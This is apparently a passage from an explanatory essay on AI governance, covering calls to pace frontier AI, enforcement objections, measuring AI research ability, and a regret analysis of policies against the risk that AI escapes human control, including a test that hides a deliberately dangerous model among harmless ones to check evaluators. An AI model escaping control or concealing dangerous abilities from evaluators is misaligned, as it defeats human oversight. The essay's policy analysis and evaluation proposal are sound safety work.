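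Companies would have to act together to slow the whole field. In his September plan, Amodei asked companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, and asked those countries' governments to attempt global coordination. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced, according to The Indian Express. Amodei accepted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

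Somebody would also have to enforce a legal limit. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also thinks rules aimed only at the largest companies would let those companies write the rules and keep competitors out.

A limit on the rate of progress also needs a way to measure that progress. Fist and Khan divide the skills needed for AI research into software engineering and "research taste", the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying. Researchers can measure software engineering skill by how long a task would take a person, and on that measure AI is improving exponentially. The evidence about research taste is less clear. A limit based only on software tasks could therefore miss a model that had become much better at choosing experiments.

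A better measure would still leave people to decide what result should trigger a restriction. Suppose a sensitive test flags 95 per cent of dangerous models but also 30 per cent of harmless ones, while a less sensitive test flags 60 per cent and 2 per cent. If a needless restriction does 30 units of harm and a missed danger does 700, the sensitive test is better only if more than about 3.3 per cent of models are dangerous. Someone who sets the trigger without estimating that share is still assuming something about it, and about how much harm a false alarm may do.

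### How much agreement a trigger can produce

Triggers can make disagreements about p matter less, though they don't remove the need to judge probabilities. Suppose the government in the earlier example adds a fourth policy, resilience with a trigger. Preparations and false alarms cost 5 in every future. If AI is going to escape control, the trigger has an 80 per cent chance of leading to restriction in time. The policy's regret is then 10 if AI stays safe, 5 if people misuse it and 145 if it escapes control.

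If the first two futures are again equally likely, the policy with the lowest average regret is as follows.

| Chance that AI escapes control | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.9% | Resilience |
| About 0.9% to 13% | Resilience with a trigger |
| Above about 13% | Restriction |

Without the trigger, someone who estimates the probability at 3 per cent would choose resilience, and someone who estimates it at 10 per cent would choose restriction. With the trigger, both would choose the same policy. Someone with an estimate of 0.38 per cent would still prefer resilience without the trigger, but would lose only about 3 points on average by accepting it to reach an agreement.

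A government that sought only to minimise its greatest possible regret would still choose restriction unless the trigger worked more than 95 per cent of the time. If it minimised average regret instead, a trigger that worked half the time would be the best choice only for estimates of catastrophe up to about 6 per cent, so the person with an estimate of 10 per cent would go back to restriction. Much of the argument would then be about the trigger's reliability. Researchers can test part of that directly by training a model to have a dangerous ability, hiding it among harmless models and seeing whether the evaluators find it.
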